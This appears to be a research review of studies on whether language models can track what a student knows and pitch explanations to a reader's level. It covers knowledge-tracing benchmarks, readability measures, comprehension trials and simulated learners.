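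Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, compared specialised models with language models on real answers from an online learning platform. They trained the specialised models on 12,800 students and tested on 1,600 others. For each test student, the models were given at least ten answers and then predicted the next forty, one by one. The language models received the student's history as text, including the wording of each question, and had to answer only "Yes" or "No".

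| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own tracing model | 72.8% | 0.674 |
| SAKT, an attention-based tracing model | 72.7% | 0.669 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 71.8% | 0.650 |
| Llama 1B, trained on student answers | 71.0% | 0.592 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 66.5% | 0.527 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 64.6% | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 58.6% | 0.579 |
| Always "right" (macro-F1 calculated) | 66.5% | 0.40 |
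| Random, in the right proportions (calculated) | 55% | 0.50 |

The table leaves out an untrained Llama 1B, which often failed to answer in the required format and scored 33.5%. None of the other prompted models beat the constant guess on accuracy, but all of them beat it on macro-F1. Failures made up a third of the answers but count for half of macro-F1, which favours any model that predicts some failures. GPT-4o mini's two scores imply that it correctly predicted about two thirds of the wrong answers, but also predicted failure for nearly half of the right ones. Random guessing would have scored 0.50 on macro-F1, so a score of 0.579 reflects some information about which students would get which questions wrong, while 0.527 reflects very little.

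Three of the four researchers work for Eedi, a company with a mathematics learning platform, and they have an interest in the result because the model at the top of the table is their own. However, SAKT and deep knowledge tracing, which other people designed, did almost as well. The choice of language models matters more, because they were small and, by March 2026, old. The yes-or-no format also left them no room to reason in writing. The trained Llama 1B came within two points of the best model on accuracy, so the prompted models may have done worse mainly because they had never seen how students on this platform typically do.

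The baseline for the 73% is probably too weak. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe it as predicting from each question's average success rate, but its score, 66.5%, is exactly the share of right answers in the test data, which a program would get by predicting success every time. A baseline that really used each question's success rate would predict failure on questions that nearly everyone fails, and would probably score higher. Almost all of the test questions also appeared in the specialised models' training data, so the models could learn which ones were hard. Some of their six-point lead therefore probably comes from information about the questions rather than the student. Researchers could separate the two by swapping students' histories and measuring how far accuracy fell.

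### When the model can read the student's answers

Older datasets record only a code for each question and whether the student got it right, so a language model has no text to work from. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) provides 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students, mostly in grades 6 to 8, with the full text of the problems and what the students wrote. In one problem, students work out how many batches of spice mix a cook can make from 9 cups of chili powder if each batch takes ¾ of a cup. The answer is 12. Older datasets would record both 27 and 1/12 only as wrong, without showing that the student who wrote 27 multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the rest of the fraction, while the student who wrote 1/12 turned the relationship upside down.

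Four open-weight models read the complete histories of 500 students and made about 27,700 predictions each. Their predictions were right between 52.3% and 56.2% of the time, while always predicting a correct answer would have been right 51.3% of the time. Their AUC (also called the C-statistic), which is the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, was between 0.51 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The models did no better after 400 earlier answers than after 50.

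This test was harder than the one Bhattacharyya and colleagues used. From every ten consecutive problems, Worden and colleagues took the first that the student got right and the first that the student got wrong, if there were both. Nearly every student contributed about as many failures as successes, so knowing that a student was strong overall helped very little. The model had to predict which problems each student would fail. Specialised models might also have struggled with that, but Worden and colleagues did not test any.

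Llama 3.3 70B tended to be too optimistic, correctly predicting 85.4% of the successes but only 12.6% of the failures. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite tendency on the other platform, so language models do not all share one bias. They do seem to misjudge how often students succeed.

The models also had to predict exactly what the student would write. When the student's answer was wrong, they predicted it between 3.7% and 13.5% of the time. This part of the test comes closest to measuring whether a model can identify what a student wrongly believes. Even a good tutor could not foresee every arithmetic slip, and without human scores it is hard to judge how low 13.5% is. The models could predict typical mistakes to some extent. Given a multiple-choice problem and no particular student, the best model picked the most popular wrong option 47.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% by chance.

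### Estimates that move against the evidence

A tutor needs not only a prediction of the student's next answer but also an estimate of each skill that changes sensibly as the student works. Hooshyar and colleagues tested for this with an older set of mathematics answers. They compared deep knowledge tracing with two versions of Llama 3 8B, one as released and one trained on the same students' records. Besides the usual scores, they measured how much the estimate for a skill changed between attempts, and how often it moved the wrong way, falling after a right answer or rising after a wrong one.

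| Model | AUC | Accuracy | Average change in the estimate | Changes against the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 75% | 0.11 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.69 | 64% | 0.12 | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 0.77 | 72% | 0.29 | 45% |

The prompted model's estimates moved in the wrong direction about half the time, no better than chance. Training improved the direction slightly but made the estimates fluctuate far more. When one student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, the trained model's estimate rose, dropped to 50% after another right answer, and then climbed to 85%, still lower than it had been two questions earlier. Training the model took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while the specialised network trained in under a minute on a much cheaper one.

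Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that language models alone cannot supply the stable assessment that tutoring needs. Their figures show that even the specialised model moved against the evidence 41% of the time. Not every such move is an error, since the Bayesian formulas can also raise a very low estimate after a wrong answer, but they never lower one after a right answer as long as mastery makes success more likely. The comparison put the language model at a disadvantage, because its prompt listed entries such as "Quiz 3948" with the name of a skill and the result, but left out the question itself. The result therefore shows that an 8-billion-parameter model handles strings of codes badly, but not how well it could use a student's own words.

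### Tracing a conversation

A tutoring chatbot has to infer what a student knows from the student's own words. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) treated each exchange in a mathematics tutorial as a small test, where the tutor sets a task and the student succeeds or fails. They used GPT-4o to mark each student turn as right or wrong and to label the skills it required, taken from the US Common Core curriculum. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to read the conversation up to the tutor's latest turn and estimate the student's mastery of each skill involved. They averaged those estimates to predict the chance that the student would answer correctly.

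They used two sets of conversations. One contains 153 tutorials between real students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot. The other contains 2,823 tutorials in which people taught students simulated by GPT-3.5.

| Method | Real students: accuracy | Real students: AUC | Simulated students: accuracy | Simulated students: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 57.8% | 0.50 | 52.6% | 0.50 |
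| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 51.0% | 0.53 | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 52.6% | 0.53 | 59.9% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.0% | 0.66 | 68.4% | 0.77 |

The language model clearly outperformed methods that rely on counting a student's past successes. The real tutorials had only four or five marked exchanges each, spread over 164 skills, so the counting methods had very little data. The language model can also use the tutor's wording and the name of a skill that never appeared in its training.

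With real students, the model's accuracy only matched that of the constant guess, and the evidence that it had learned anything about them is its AUC of 0.66. The large gain was on simulated students, who, as Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge, are unlikely to behave like real ones. GPT-4o, which marked the students' answers, was accurate 76% of the time on the last turn of the real tutorials. On a smaller sample that human annotators also marked, GPT-4o was accurate 83% of the time and the annotators 86%. Some of the model's apparent errors must therefore be GPT-4o's marking mistakes.

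Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues*, had less success with the same simulated students and a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. It predicted the outcome of the next student turn with about 64% accuracy, compared with 52% to 54% for simple methods that saw only the type of each tutor move. But its F1, weighted by how common each outcome was, was about 0.50, slightly below that of the simple methods. A program that always predicted the same outcome would get the same two scores if that outcome occurred in 64% of turns, so the higher accuracy may not reflect any tracking of the student.

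In one of the real tutorials, the tutor asks for the point Y on a line from X to Z such that XY is three times as long as YZ. The student correctly works out that the whole line is about 12.8 long. The tutor asks how to use this to find Y, and the student wants to divide the line into three parts instead of four. Before that mistake, the larger model had already lowered its estimate for the relevant skill from 0.62 to 0.35, although the student's only answer had been right. Scarlatos and colleagues attribute the drop to the model detecting that the next step was harder. Accounting for difficulty makes for a good prediction, but the estimate is supposed to measure what the student has mastered, and nothing had happened to reduce that.

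In *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (May 2026) estimate the student's ability and the difficulty of the tutor's next task separately. They compute the chance of success from the gap between the two, using a formula from item response theory, a standard statistical approach to test design. This barely improved predictions, raising AUC from 0.649 to 0.653 on a larger set of tutorials with real students and from 0.760 to 0.766 on the simulated students. The difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.37 with how often students actually failed on each skill, which is respectable given that the model was never trained directly on difficulty.

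The ability estimates are harder to judge. Huang and colleagues show that they rise smoothly with practice and take this as a sign of realistic learning. In their worked example, a student gets four of five tasks wrong while the ability estimate climbs from 0.22 to 0.63. The last error is a miscount of the boxes in a diagram. The student may have been learning from the tutor's hints, as Huang and colleagues suggest, or the model may have learned to raise its estimate as a tutorial goes on, whoever the student is. A test after the tutorial could decide between these explanations.

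### A written summary as the estimate

Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, use two language models to estimate what a student knows. The first, the encoder, turns the student's answers into a short written summary of their knowledge. The second, the decoder, is given only that summary and a new question, and predicts whether the student will answer correctly, so a vague or mistaken summary leads to bad predictions. Unlike a mastery score, a summary can describe a specific wrong belief. A teacher can also read the summary and correct it.

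To see what the summaries capture, Berthon and van der Schaar invented students with known gaps. One had mastered addition, subtraction and multiplication but not division, forgot to carry when adding, and failed with negative numbers and with any sum involving a 6. A conventional model gave this student 0.59 for addition, 0.53 for subtraction, 0.76 for multiplication and 0.23 for division. The addition and subtraction scores indicate a problem but don't identify it. The written summary included the difficulty with negative results and a possible problem with multiplying by 6 or 7, but it omitted the carrying error and described the student as excellent at addition.

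Given the true description of an invented student, GPT-4o predicted the student's answers with 98% accuracy. When it had to write the description itself from the student's answers, accuracy fell to 80%. Working out what a student knew was therefore much harder than using that knowledge to predict answers. Similarly, the models in *SimpleToM* predicted behaviour far better once reminded of what the person knew. Training the encoder on the success of its predictions made the summaries more accurate overall, but did not make it significantly better at detecting misconceptions.

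Real students came from Eedi and from XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese school platform.

| Method | Eedi: accuracy | Eedi: AUC | XES3G5M: accuracy | XES3G5M: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "right" | 68% | 0.50 | 85% | 0.50 |
| AKT, a specialised tracing model | 72% | 0.66 | 87% | 0.68 |
| KaNCD, a specialised model of fixed knowledge | 65% | 0.64 | 85% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, from the full record | 71% | – | 81% | – |
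| GPT-5, from its own summary | 68% | – | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 summary, read by a trained Gemma 3 12B | 70% | 0.73 | 83% | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B, from the full record | 67% | 0.76 | 33% | 0.78 |

Without any training on student data, GPT-5 came within a point of the best specialised model on Eedi, but on XES3G5M it did worse than always predicting success. Gemma's results in the last row help explain this. Its predictions on XES3G5M were right only 33% of the time, but its AUC was 0.78, meaning that it generally gave a higher chance of success to answers that turned out right than to those that turned out wrong. It predicted failure far too often, an error that a small amount of data from the platform could correct.

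This is the best evidence in favour of language models on this task, with two reservations. The specialised models need a lot of data, but on Eedi they had only a few hundred students to learn from, compared with 12,800 in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' study. A model can also rank answers well by estimating how hard the questions are and how strong the students are, without identifying which ideas a given student lacks.

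GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and ran here with minimal reasoning, so its scores are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 could do. Written reasoning has helped a little so far, raising one model's accuracy from 54.0% to 55.8% in Worden and colleagues' test. Karbasi's dissertation, from November 2026, includes a preliminary system that reasons in writing before each prediction, but reports only that it ranks answers better than chance. Models that use only records of right and wrong answers may also have little room to improve. Three specialised models with different designs all scored between 71.8% and 72.8% on the same data, as one would expect if slips and guesses account for much of the remaining error.

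### What the classroom supplies

All of these studies used school mathematics, which suits the method unusually well. Curriculum designers have already divided it into skills, each question has a right answer, and a wrong answer often shows where the student went wrong. Nobody has drawn up a similar list of skills for most of what people ask chatbots about. A patient's understanding of lymphoma, for example, might be divided into thirty concepts or three hundred, and there is no bank of questions that thousands of earlier patients have answered.

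The prediction also covers only whether the student will answer correctly, not what the student knows. A student who wrote 27 and a student who wrote 1/12 count as the same outcome, though they need different explanations. Whether a tutor would act on a good estimate is a separate question.

These predictions depend heavily on the student's record of earlier answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues made no predictions until a student had answered ten questions, and Worden and colleagues waited for fifty. A chatbot usually has to give its first explanation before the user has answered any questions.

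## Explanations written for a stated audience

A user who says "I'm in high school" leaves the chatbot less to guess, but the model still has to write something that suits that level. Researchers test this step on its own by naming the audience in the prompt, so that a wrong guess about the audience can't explain a poor fit.

Researchers mainly measure how well an explanation fits its stated audience by applying a readability formula, asking raters to guess the intended audience, asking readers what was new or unclear to them, or testing what readers have learned. Raters may recognise the intended level from the style alone, and readers may feel they have understood something when they haven't. A test is more direct, but some readers may have known the answers already. All four methods are applied to a finished text, unlike measures that follow a conversation turn by turn.

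### Short words, unknown concepts

Readability formulas are the cheapest measure. One of the best known, Flesch Reading Ease, uses only the length of sentences and words:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher Flesch Reading Ease scores mean easier text. Suppose a doctor tells a lymphoma patient, "The node is hot on the scan." All seven words have one syllable, so the sentence scores 115, close to the highest score possible. If the doctor instead says, "The lymph node took up a lot of the radioactive sugar from the injection, which can be a sign of active cancer," the sentence scores 65, although a newcomer could understand only this version.

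Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, the most popular formula in research on plain-language summaries, correlated with the ratings at only 0.16. The best of the eight, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37. Ratings by Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.56 when the model was told to ignore formulas and use its own judgement.

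One summary described a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, but most of the formulas placed it at college level or above. The formulas penalise its long medical terms but don't account for its explanation that the syndrome is a very serious lung disease. The correlations are rough because they come from only 60 summaries. They also use average ratings, so even a perfect formula would predict only what readers in general find easy.

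### One question, three levels

*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of writing for a stated level. The researchers collected 13,392 questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" and had language models answer each one separately for an adult with an elementary school education, one with a high school education, and one with a PhD in the subject of the question. They prompted the models for a concise explanation without greetings or ornamental words.

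For 400 of the questions, three raters read each of GPT-4's answers without knowing the intended level and chose the level it seemed to suit. The majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Raters thought most of the answers suited high school.

An elementary-level answer about blood types mentioned "molecules" and "antigens", and raters placed it at high school level. The answer did explain antigens, as identifiers that the immune system uses to recognise the body's own cells, so the raters may have been reacting to the word more than to any real difficulty in understanding the answer. A high school-level answer about the folds of the brain used the terms "sulci" and "gyri", and raters placed it at graduate level.

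For comparison, Joshi and colleagues searched the web for human-written answers to 40 questions that suited each level. They took the elementary answers from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, the high school ones from blogs and pages for lay readers, and the graduate ones from journals and research papers. Raters matched 79% of these answers to the intended level. Because nobody wrote the answers for the study, this figure doesn't measure how well people do when asked to write for a stated reader. Raters could also probably tell a journal from Reddit by its style.

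GPT-4 did change its writing with the stated level, mostly in length and vocabulary.

| Average for GPT-4's answers | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Words per sentence | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |

The scores differed in the right direction, but scores within each level typically varied by about 14 points, more than the gap between neighbouring levels. On the usual scale, the average elementary answer was at a high school reading level. Llama 3.2 3B separated the levels more clearly, with averages from 61 down to 35, while a small version of DeepSeek R1 hardly separated them (34, 35 and 31).

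In a second study, Joshi and colleagues asked adults with different levels of education whether an answer introduced a concept they hadn't known and, if so, whether it connected to something they did know. An answer counted as informative only if both were true. This is close to Lee and colleagues' idea of a good reply, which introduces new concepts whose prerequisites the person already knows. In relative terms, the web texts were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 did especially badly with physics graduates, for whom only 19% of the questions had an informative answer at their own level.

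That 19% partly reflects the study's design. The graduate prompt told GPT-4 that the user would check important information against the answer and might use it to teach a class. An answer that suits those purposes need not contain anything new to a physicist. An answer can also help by connecting two things the reader already knows, which is a failure by this measure. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 write for a stated level.

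### What else is in the prompt

In a study of film recommendations, a newer model's wording clearly varied with the user's stated expertise. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had gpt-oss 120b explain to users why a system had recommended a film. Some prompts described the user as an occasional viewer who did not know how such systems work, some described the user as familiar with them and with basic machine learning, and some gave no description. The prompts also varied in whether they included the user's viewing history, the goal of making the system transparent, and technical information about how the system chose the film.

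Two of the researchers checked 180 of the explanations. Those for lay users avoided jargon, while those for knowledgeable users often mentioned algorithms, collaborative filtering or knowledge graphs. But the technical information the model received affected reading ease more than the user's stated expertise did. The model may have treated it as content to pass on, whoever the reader was. A chatbot given a specialist article in its prompt could have the same problem when answering a patient's question.

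High ratings can be weak evidence that an explanation suits its audience. In a study of 216 people, participants tended to prefer explanations that were harder to read (a correlation of −0.31 between reading ease and rating) and longer (0.46 between length and rating). The shortest explanations, about one sentence each, got the lowest ratings, so people may have been rewarding detail rather than difficulty. Participants gave the highest ratings to a version for lay users in which the model had no information about the viewer's history or how the system worked and had to make up its reasons. No participant saw the explanations written for knowledgeable users, so the study cannot show whether those suited anyone.

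### Explanations that people like but do not learn from

Comprehension tests can contradict both readability formulas and readers' ratings. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, gave 150 people without medical training summaries of biomedical research, some written by humans and some by a language model. The model's summaries scored as easier to read on three formulas, and readers rated them about the same as the human ones. But readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings to the version the model had been told to make especially simple.

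Models do better when their explanations are compared with the original technical text. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study at Google that tested 4,563 people on texts about medicine, law, finance and other subjects. People who read versions simplified by Gemini 1.5 answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those who read the originals. For biomedical articles, the gain was 14.6 percentage points. The researchers excluded anyone with an educational background in the subject, so the result shows that a single simplified version can help a broad category of readers.

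Explanations meant to teach a skill are a harder test. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people an efficient way to find a fault in an electrical circuit. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result rules out half of them. A program learned this strategy from examples, and language models turned it into explanations for people without a technical background. Three models acting as judges rated these explanations above ones that a single model had written directly from the program's rules, and above hand-made explanations that had taught people successfully in earlier studies of other tasks.

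The human trial had 144 participants. One group received the model-written explanations, another received short ones written by experts, and a third learned only from practice with feedback. All three groups then chose tests for circuits, water pipes and a search through an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any task, so the high ratings did not predict an advantage for learners.

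Ai and colleagues found that, among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those given expert-written explanations did much better on circuits than those given the model's explanations or practice alone. They suggest that the model's longer explanations demanded too much effort for the task. That is plausible, but they made this comparison after the main analysis had found nothing, and they sorted people by a single question. The result justifies little more than another trial with a proper test of prior knowledge.

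Model-written guidance can sometimes help beginners. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o analysed experienced mathematics tutors' responses to students' mistakes and wrote guidance from them. Novice tutors who received this guidance wrote better replies than those who received experts' own guidance. The benefit may have come more from the examples of good practice given to the model than from its skill at addressing novices. GPT-4o also graded the replies, although the researchers compared its grades with those of human tutors. The "novices" were people who reported no experience of tutoring mathematics, and everyone in the same condition received the same guidance.

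### Two readers with the same label

A text can suit an audience on average but still suit many of its members badly. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each with about 200 people, using summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. The participants would all count as "the general public" in a prompt, but they reported different levels of familiarity with the topics. Those who knew little about a topic had the best reading experience with the simplest version. Those who knew more liked all three versions about equally, but they were more likely to skip parts of the simplest one, most often the part about the study's limitations.

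In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read six summaries of health research. Experts had written the first three for the public. For the other three, participants first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions about the research, and the chatbot then wrote a summary based on the conversation. The average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the experts' summaries to 9.83 with the personalised ones. Scores rose for 27 people and fell for 13.

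Personalisation may not have caused the rise. Before reading the chatbot's summaries, participants had already discussed the research with it, and they had also had more practice because they always read the experts' summaries first. They rated the personalised summaries higher on all nine scales, including how well the text matched their level of knowledge, but their ratings were almost unrelated to their comprehension. Education, health literacy and familiarity with the topic did not predict who gained, though with 50 people only a strong relationship would have been detectable.

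Chan and colleagues also tested how models use information about a reader, this time without new human readers. They measured how much of the extra help each participant had requested was included in a summary. GPT-5.2 covered 33% of it with no information about the participant and 55% with a profile from a survey of their background, health knowledge and interests. But with the profile, the share of added explanations supported by medical literature fell from 64% to 51%, as judged by GPT-5.2.

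In another part of this test, Chan and colleagues gave the models a record of the help that either the participant or someone with a similar profile had requested with an earlier, similar text. GPT-5.2 covered 50.5% of the participant's requests with either record. For the other four models, the results with the two records differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The models apparently used the record as evidence of what people like the participant want explained.

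Labels in everyday use are often less informative than the ones in these experiments. Joshi and colleagues' graduate prompt specified a PhD in the subject of the question, but a person's expertise varies by subject. Cao and Huang describe a computer science PhD student who asks about quantum computing in the right terms but is a novice in physics. An explanation written for "a PhD student" could be too hard for that reader to follow. A more precise label would help that student, but it would not reveal a particular misunderstanding, such as the lymphoma patient's belief that "transformed" means "spread".

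## Explanations adjusted during a conversation

In a conversation, a model can try again when a reader misunderstands its explanation. A patient who thinks that "transformed" means "spread" may ask which organ the lymphoma has reached, and a chatbot that recognises the mistake can correct it in its next reply. To do so, it has to estimate what the patient knows, write a reply that fits the estimate, and revise the estimate when the patient responds.

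*KNOWSIM*, the source of the lymphoma case, covers this whole process. Lee and colleagues recorded 705 conversations between people and chatbots and built simulated users whose knowledge changes during a conversation.

### Conversations with 235 people

The researchers used a ten-question test to sort the participants, who were online workers, into novices, intermediates and advanced users. About half worked on competition mathematics problems with a chatbot. The others discussed questions from a professional field of their choice, such as psychology or education. Everyone had three conversations, either with one model that followed a different strategy each time or with three models that followed the same instructions.

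Under the comprehensive strategy, the model answered the question and covered prerequisites and related ideas, in up to ten sentences per reply. Under the Socratic strategy, it wrote two or three short sentences and usually asked one question to make the person reason. Under the adaptive strategy, it reassessed the person's level with each message. It treated anyone who asked a vague question without technical vocabulary as a novice and explained one concept in plain language. Someone who used some terminology and attempted some reasoning got a confirmation, one new idea and something to think about. An advanced user could get two new ideas. The model was instructed to assume the person was a novice if in doubt.

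This strategy revises a label with three values, not an estimate for each concept, and it relies partly on vocabulary, which was a poor guide to knowledge in *RecQuest*. The three strategies also differ in reply length and number of questions, so even if the adaptive strategy clearly performed best, that would not prove that the model's estimates had helped. To show that, researchers would need to compare it with replies that the model had fitted to a different person's level.

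Lee and colleagues do not report learning results or ratings for the adaptive strategy at each level. They pool the three strategies and mention only that the best one differed between levels. Their comparison of models comes closer to an answer, because all three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) had instructions to adapt their explanations to what the student appeared to understand. The table gives the averages for mathematics. Participants rated on a ten-point scale how well the explanations fitted their level and to what extent the chatbot gave them too much at once.

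| Condition and level | Learning gain | Fit to level | Too much at once | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strategies, novices | 0.12 | 3.35 | 3.87 | 13.1 |
| Three strategies, intermediates | 0.10 | 4.82 | 3.88 | 12.8 |
| Three strategies, advanced | 0.04 | 5.87 | 3.21 | 6.4 |
| Three models told to adapt, novices | 0.02 | 4.97 | 2.83 | 7.9 |
| Three models told to adapt, intermediates | 0.17 | 5.67 | 2.55 | 6.9 |
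| Three models told to adapt, advanced | −0.15 | 6.53 | 2.61 | 5.5 |

The learning gain is the number of points gained between knowledge tests before and after the conversation, divided by the number missed on the first test. Someone who goes from 4 to 7 out of 10 has a gain of 0.5. The measure is unstable when the first score is high, since a drop from 9 to 8 counts as −1, so the negative average for advanced users means little.

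The novices who talked to the three adapting models gained almost nothing. This does not prove that adapting was useless, because no group worked without a chatbot and the problems were hard for a single sitting. But telling these models to adapt was clearly not enough for them to teach novices much.

Novices in mathematics also gave the lowest ratings for fit. In the professional fields, these ratings hardly varied with level, so the poor fit for novices may be specific to mathematics or to problems this hard.

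### Explanations that feel right

Among the 41 mathematics novices, those who thought the explanations suited their level better tended to learn less (a correlation of −0.32). Across all levels, people who gave the conversations higher overall ratings also tended to learn less (−0.27).

Correlations like these have several possible explanations. A reply pitched at what someone already understands may feel comfortable because it contains little to learn. The people who learned most may also have noticed most clearly how much they had not understood. Ratings were also a poor substitute for a test in *ReLay*. Lee and colleagues argue that training chatbots on people's preferences, as developers commonly do, rewards a complete answer in one message and gives little guidance on how to spread it over several.

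### A simulated user who learns

Studies with real people are slow, and nobody can directly observe what a person knows. Researchers know what a simulated user knows, so they can check after every reply whether the model explained something the user needed and could follow.

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 break the reference answer to each question into roughly 10 to 30 concepts, linked by prerequisites. Each concept has one of the four labels introduced earlier, scored 0 for "unaware", 1 for "struggling", 2 for "partial" and 3 for "knows well". A simulated novice starts by knowing 10% of the concepts well and being unaware of half of them. An intermediate user starts by knowing 55% well, and an advanced user 80%.

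Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes the user's messages. It must not mention concepts the user is unaware of, and it makes mistakes about those the user is struggling with. After each reply from the chatbot, Gemini also judges whether the reply explained each concept well, touched on it or left it out. Fixed rules then update the user's state:

- A good explanation moves a concept up one step. A brief mention only moves it from "unaware" to "struggling".
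- Prerequisites set a ceiling. A concept can reach "knows well" only if the user knows all its prerequisites well, and "partial" only if each of them is at least "partial".
- Every concept mentioned adds to the user's mental load $L_t$, by 1.75 if the user was unaware of it, 1.00 if struggling, 0.70 if partial and 0.35 if it was well known. The user's own attempts at reasoning add more.
- The user has a capacity $\tau$ of 0.55 times the number of concepts, rounded, with a minimum of 2. When the load exceeds it, each explanation counts for only a fraction $\eta_t$ of a step, and the fractions add up over later turns.

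$$\eta_t = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{L_t - \tau}{\tau}\right)^2}$$

The simulated user never forgets anything. The conversation ends when the user knows 80% of the concepts well, stops making progress, or reaches 15 turns.

The states before and after each turn yield three measures. Knowledge gain is the total number of steps by which concepts $v$ rose between the start and the last turn $T$:

$$KG = \sum_{v} \max\bigl(0,\ s_T(v) - s_0(v)\bigr)$$

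Delivery calibration measures whether the chatbot explained the right things. It combines precision and recall in the same way as an F1 score:

$$DC = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad P = \frac{\sum_t |A_t|}{\sum_t |E_t|}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_t |A_t|}{\sum_t |Z_t|}$$

Here $E_t$ is the set of concepts that the chatbot explained in a turn, $Z_t$ is the set that the user was ready to learn, and $A_t$ is the set of concepts in both sets that the user then made progress on. The score falls when a chatbot repeats what the user knows, explains things too early, or skips concepts that the user is ready for.

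Cognitive overload is the average load as a share of capacity, counted as 1 in any turn where the load exceeds it:

$$CO = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \min\left(1, \frac{L_t}{\tau}\right)$$

### Three concepts explained in two ways

Suppose a question about lymphoma involves only three concepts, each a prerequisite for the next: what a lymphoma is, that some lymphomas grow slowly and others fast, and that a slow one can become a fast one. A patient knows the first well, is struggling with the second and unaware of the third. With three concepts, the capacity is 2.

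One chatbot explains all three concepts in every reply. The load is 0.35 + 1.00 + 1.75 = 3.10, which is over capacity, so each explanation counts for 0.77 of a step. After one reply, the patient's understanding hasn't changed. After the second, the two explanations of each concept add up to more than a whole step, so the patient now partly understands slow and fast growth, and has gone from being unaware of transformation to struggling with it.

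Another chatbot explains only one concept, slow and fast growth, and explains it twice. The load is 1.00 the first time and 0.70 the second, both well within capacity. The patient moves up a step each time and ends up knowing the concept well, but still hasn't heard of transformation.

| After two replies | Knowledge gain | Delivery calibration | Cognitive overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything each time | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
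| One concept at a time | 2 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

For the middle column, a concept counts as ready to learn if the patient does not know it well and its prerequisites would allow at least "partial" knowledge. The first chatbot gave six explanations, but only one improved the patient's knowledge of a concept they were ready to learn (P = 1/6). It had two chances to do this, one in each turn (R = 1/2). Both of the second chatbot's explanations succeeded (P = 1), but it did not explain transformation, which the patient also became ready to learn in the second turn (R = 2/3).

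The two patients have the same knowledge gain, so a ranking by that measure alone would not distinguish them. However, the second is ready to learn about transformation properly, while the first has a confused idea of it and an incomplete grasp of what it depends on.

### Nine models, and what they explained in vain

Lee and colleagues tested nine models on 30 mathematics problems and 30 professional questions, each with a novice, an intermediate and an advanced simulated user.

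| Model | Knowledge gain, novices | Overload, novices | Delivery, novices | Delivery, intermediates | Delivery, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 0.092 | 0.121 | 0.109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 15.1 | 0.936 | 0.093 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 0.940 | 0.088 | 0.119 | 0.102 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 14.4 | 0.934 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 0.090 | 0.128 | 0.107 |
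| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.9 | 0.877 | 0.079 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 12.6 | 0.946 | 0.075 | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 11.8 | 0.927 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.117 |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average rank across these measures and another model's rating of the conversation. DeepSeek V4 produced the largest gains in novices but overloaded them, like the chatbot that explains everything each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best delivery score with advanced users and the worst with intermediate users.

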